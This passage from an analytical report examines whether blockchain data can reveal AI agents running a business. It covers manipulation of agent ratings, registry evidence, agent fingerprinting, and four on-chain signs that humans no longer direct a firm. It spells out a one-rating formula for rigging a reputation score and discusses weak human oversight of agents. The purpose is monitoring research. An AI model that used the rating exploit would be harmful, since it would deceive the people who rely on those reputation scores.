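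These shares may be too high because the rule excludes smart contracts as funders, but not the ordinary addresses from which exchanges often pay customers. The percentage for BNB Smart Chain also represents only about 45 of 76 reviewers. Still, members of the largest groups worked through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores with the same tags, which is hard to explain as independent opinion. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid or used the agent.

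Ratings are also extremely easy to change. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating can move the average to any target *t*:

new rating = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

Suppose the example firm has 50 ratings averaging 95 out of 100. A competitor could lower the average to 20 with one rating of −3,730, which the contract would accept because it doesn't limit scores to between 0 and 100. Submitting a rating on Base typically costs about a quarter of a cent, while the firm's good record, as described earlier, was worth about $24,000 to it. The standard's designers warn against using the raw average and expect others to build systems that filter out bad reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues say the reviewer-rating systems this would require don't exist yet.

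Whether a business has registered an AI agent is weak evidence of whether AI runs it. A person can register an agent that doesn't exist, and the example firm's agents can trade for years without registering. Even an accurate entry wouldn't show how closely a human supervises the agent.

### What the example firm's payments would show

If an analyst sorted the example firm's payments as Ling and colleagues did, its data purchases would count as unattributed because the money goes to an unrelated provider. That would suggest the firm is a real customer, but it would not show that the customer is an AI agent.

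Suppose the developer gives ten agents a wallet each, all funded from one address. One agent cleans the retailer's sales figures and charges the others five cents a file. Those payments would count as internal even though the agent did useful work, just as departments billing each other do not add to a company's sales. Counting them as trade would overestimate the size of the business, but an analyst who dismissed all internal payments as fake would underestimate how much the agents do.

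The data provider has better evidence than the analyst because it also sees the web requests. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes an experiment in recognizing which AI agent system is visiting a website. It recorded how different agents explored the site and compared their network traffic and behavior with those of people and conventional web crawlers. This method could help the provider tell an AI agent from a simple script that makes identical payments. It would not show whether the developer had asked for that purchase or had forgotten that the agent existed.

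Marino and Juels want researchers to look for similar "signatures" of agents in blockchain transactions. They also suggest that platforms such as stablecoin issuers could ask for proof of human approval, for example through a phone's biometric check, when a payment looks unusual. Such proof would be stronger evidence of human involvement than a signature from a private key, though the person might approve the payment without reading it.

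### Possible signs that humans no longer direct the firm

A change in an organization's behavior may be more informative than any single payment. The table lists four changes that could follow if people stopped directing the example firm. They are inferred from how such a firm would work and have not been tested as indicators, and each has an innocent explanation.

| Change on the blockchain | Why it might matter | Innocent explanation |
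|---|---|---|
| The wallet stops requiring human signers | No person can block a payment | The owners moved the money to a company or replaced old keys |
| Only tokens held by agents vote | Humans may have stopped taking part | The owners told their agents how to vote |
| Payments to the owners end | Nobody may be collecting the profit | The owners are saving, or take their money through a bank |
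| Spending shifts from contractors to computing | AI agents may have replaced the people | Computing became cheaper, or the contractors now get paid another way |

#### Signers

Suppose a firm's wallet needs two of three signatures, and its rules are then changed so that an AI agent can sign alone. If the wallet is a smart contract, the ledger would show the change but not which of the old keys belonged to humans. An observer would have to learn that from the firm or another record.

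Organizations also remove signers for administrative reasons. Curia, which votes in the DAO that governs the Arbitrum blockchain, describes a proposal to close the DAO's service that provides signers and transfer its authority to the Arbitrum Foundation. Curia opposed the plan because it would concentrate power, but the power would have passed from one group of people to another. An observer who saw only the old signers disappear might have wrongly concluded that no humans were left.

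#### Votes

If the firm were a DAO and every vote came from tokens held by AI agents, its human investors might have lost interest, as many token holders do, or they might be voting through the agents. Event Horizon has designed a system for Arbitrum in which each voter tells an AI agent their general wishes. The agent then votes on their behalf until told otherwise, and reports what it has done.

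*Slaying the Dragon* (2025) warns that humans would have poor control if AI agents replaced most human activity in DAOs. In a system like Event Horizon's, this could happen gradually. An investor might read every report in January and none by December, while the agent's voting pattern stayed the same. The ledger would record the token holders and their votes, but not when the investor stopped paying attention.

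#### Payments to owners

If the developer has taken $2,000 a month from the firm and the payments stop, the developer may have died, lost the key or walked away. But owners often leave profits in a growing business, and the developer might be saving to cover the retailer's $80,000 claim. The firm could also be paying the developer at a new address that the analyst hasn't linked to the developer.

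Six months without a payment would be unremarkable, but ten years of growing savings that nobody touched would be harder to explain, so this sign is more useful for finding organizations that people abandoned long ago than for noticing a recent loss of control.

#### Spending on computing

If the firm's monthly payments to contractors fall from $8,000 to $1,000 while its computing bill rises from $30,000 to $34,000, AI agents have probably taken over some of the contractors' work. This is the weakest of the four signs because a developer could replace every contractor with software and still direct the work, choosing each project personally. The firm might also have started paying contractors through an exchange, which would hide the individual payments.

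#### Several signs at once

Several changes together are stronger evidence if they have separate causes, but they often share one. Suppose the developer forms a company, moves the savings into a custodial wallet in the company's name and takes a salary by bank transfer. The old signers would disappear and the on-chain payments to the owner would end in the same week, even though the developer was probably more involved than before.

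False alarms could also outnumber real cases. If 20 out of 1,000 organizations had lost human direction, a sign that appears in 80% of those and 10% of the other 980 would flag 16 real cases and 98 false ones, so only 14% of the flagged organizations would have the problem. To find the actual rates, researchers would need organizations whose level of human direction they knew from interviews or internal records. The 270 addresses that Niedermayer and colleagues used would not work, because they are labeled only for whether software sent transactions without oversight.

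A developer could also stop directing the firm without causing any of the four changes. If the developer kept a key but had a program approve whatever the agent proposed, and $2,000 still arrived automatically each month, the ledger could look just as it did when the developer read every invoice.
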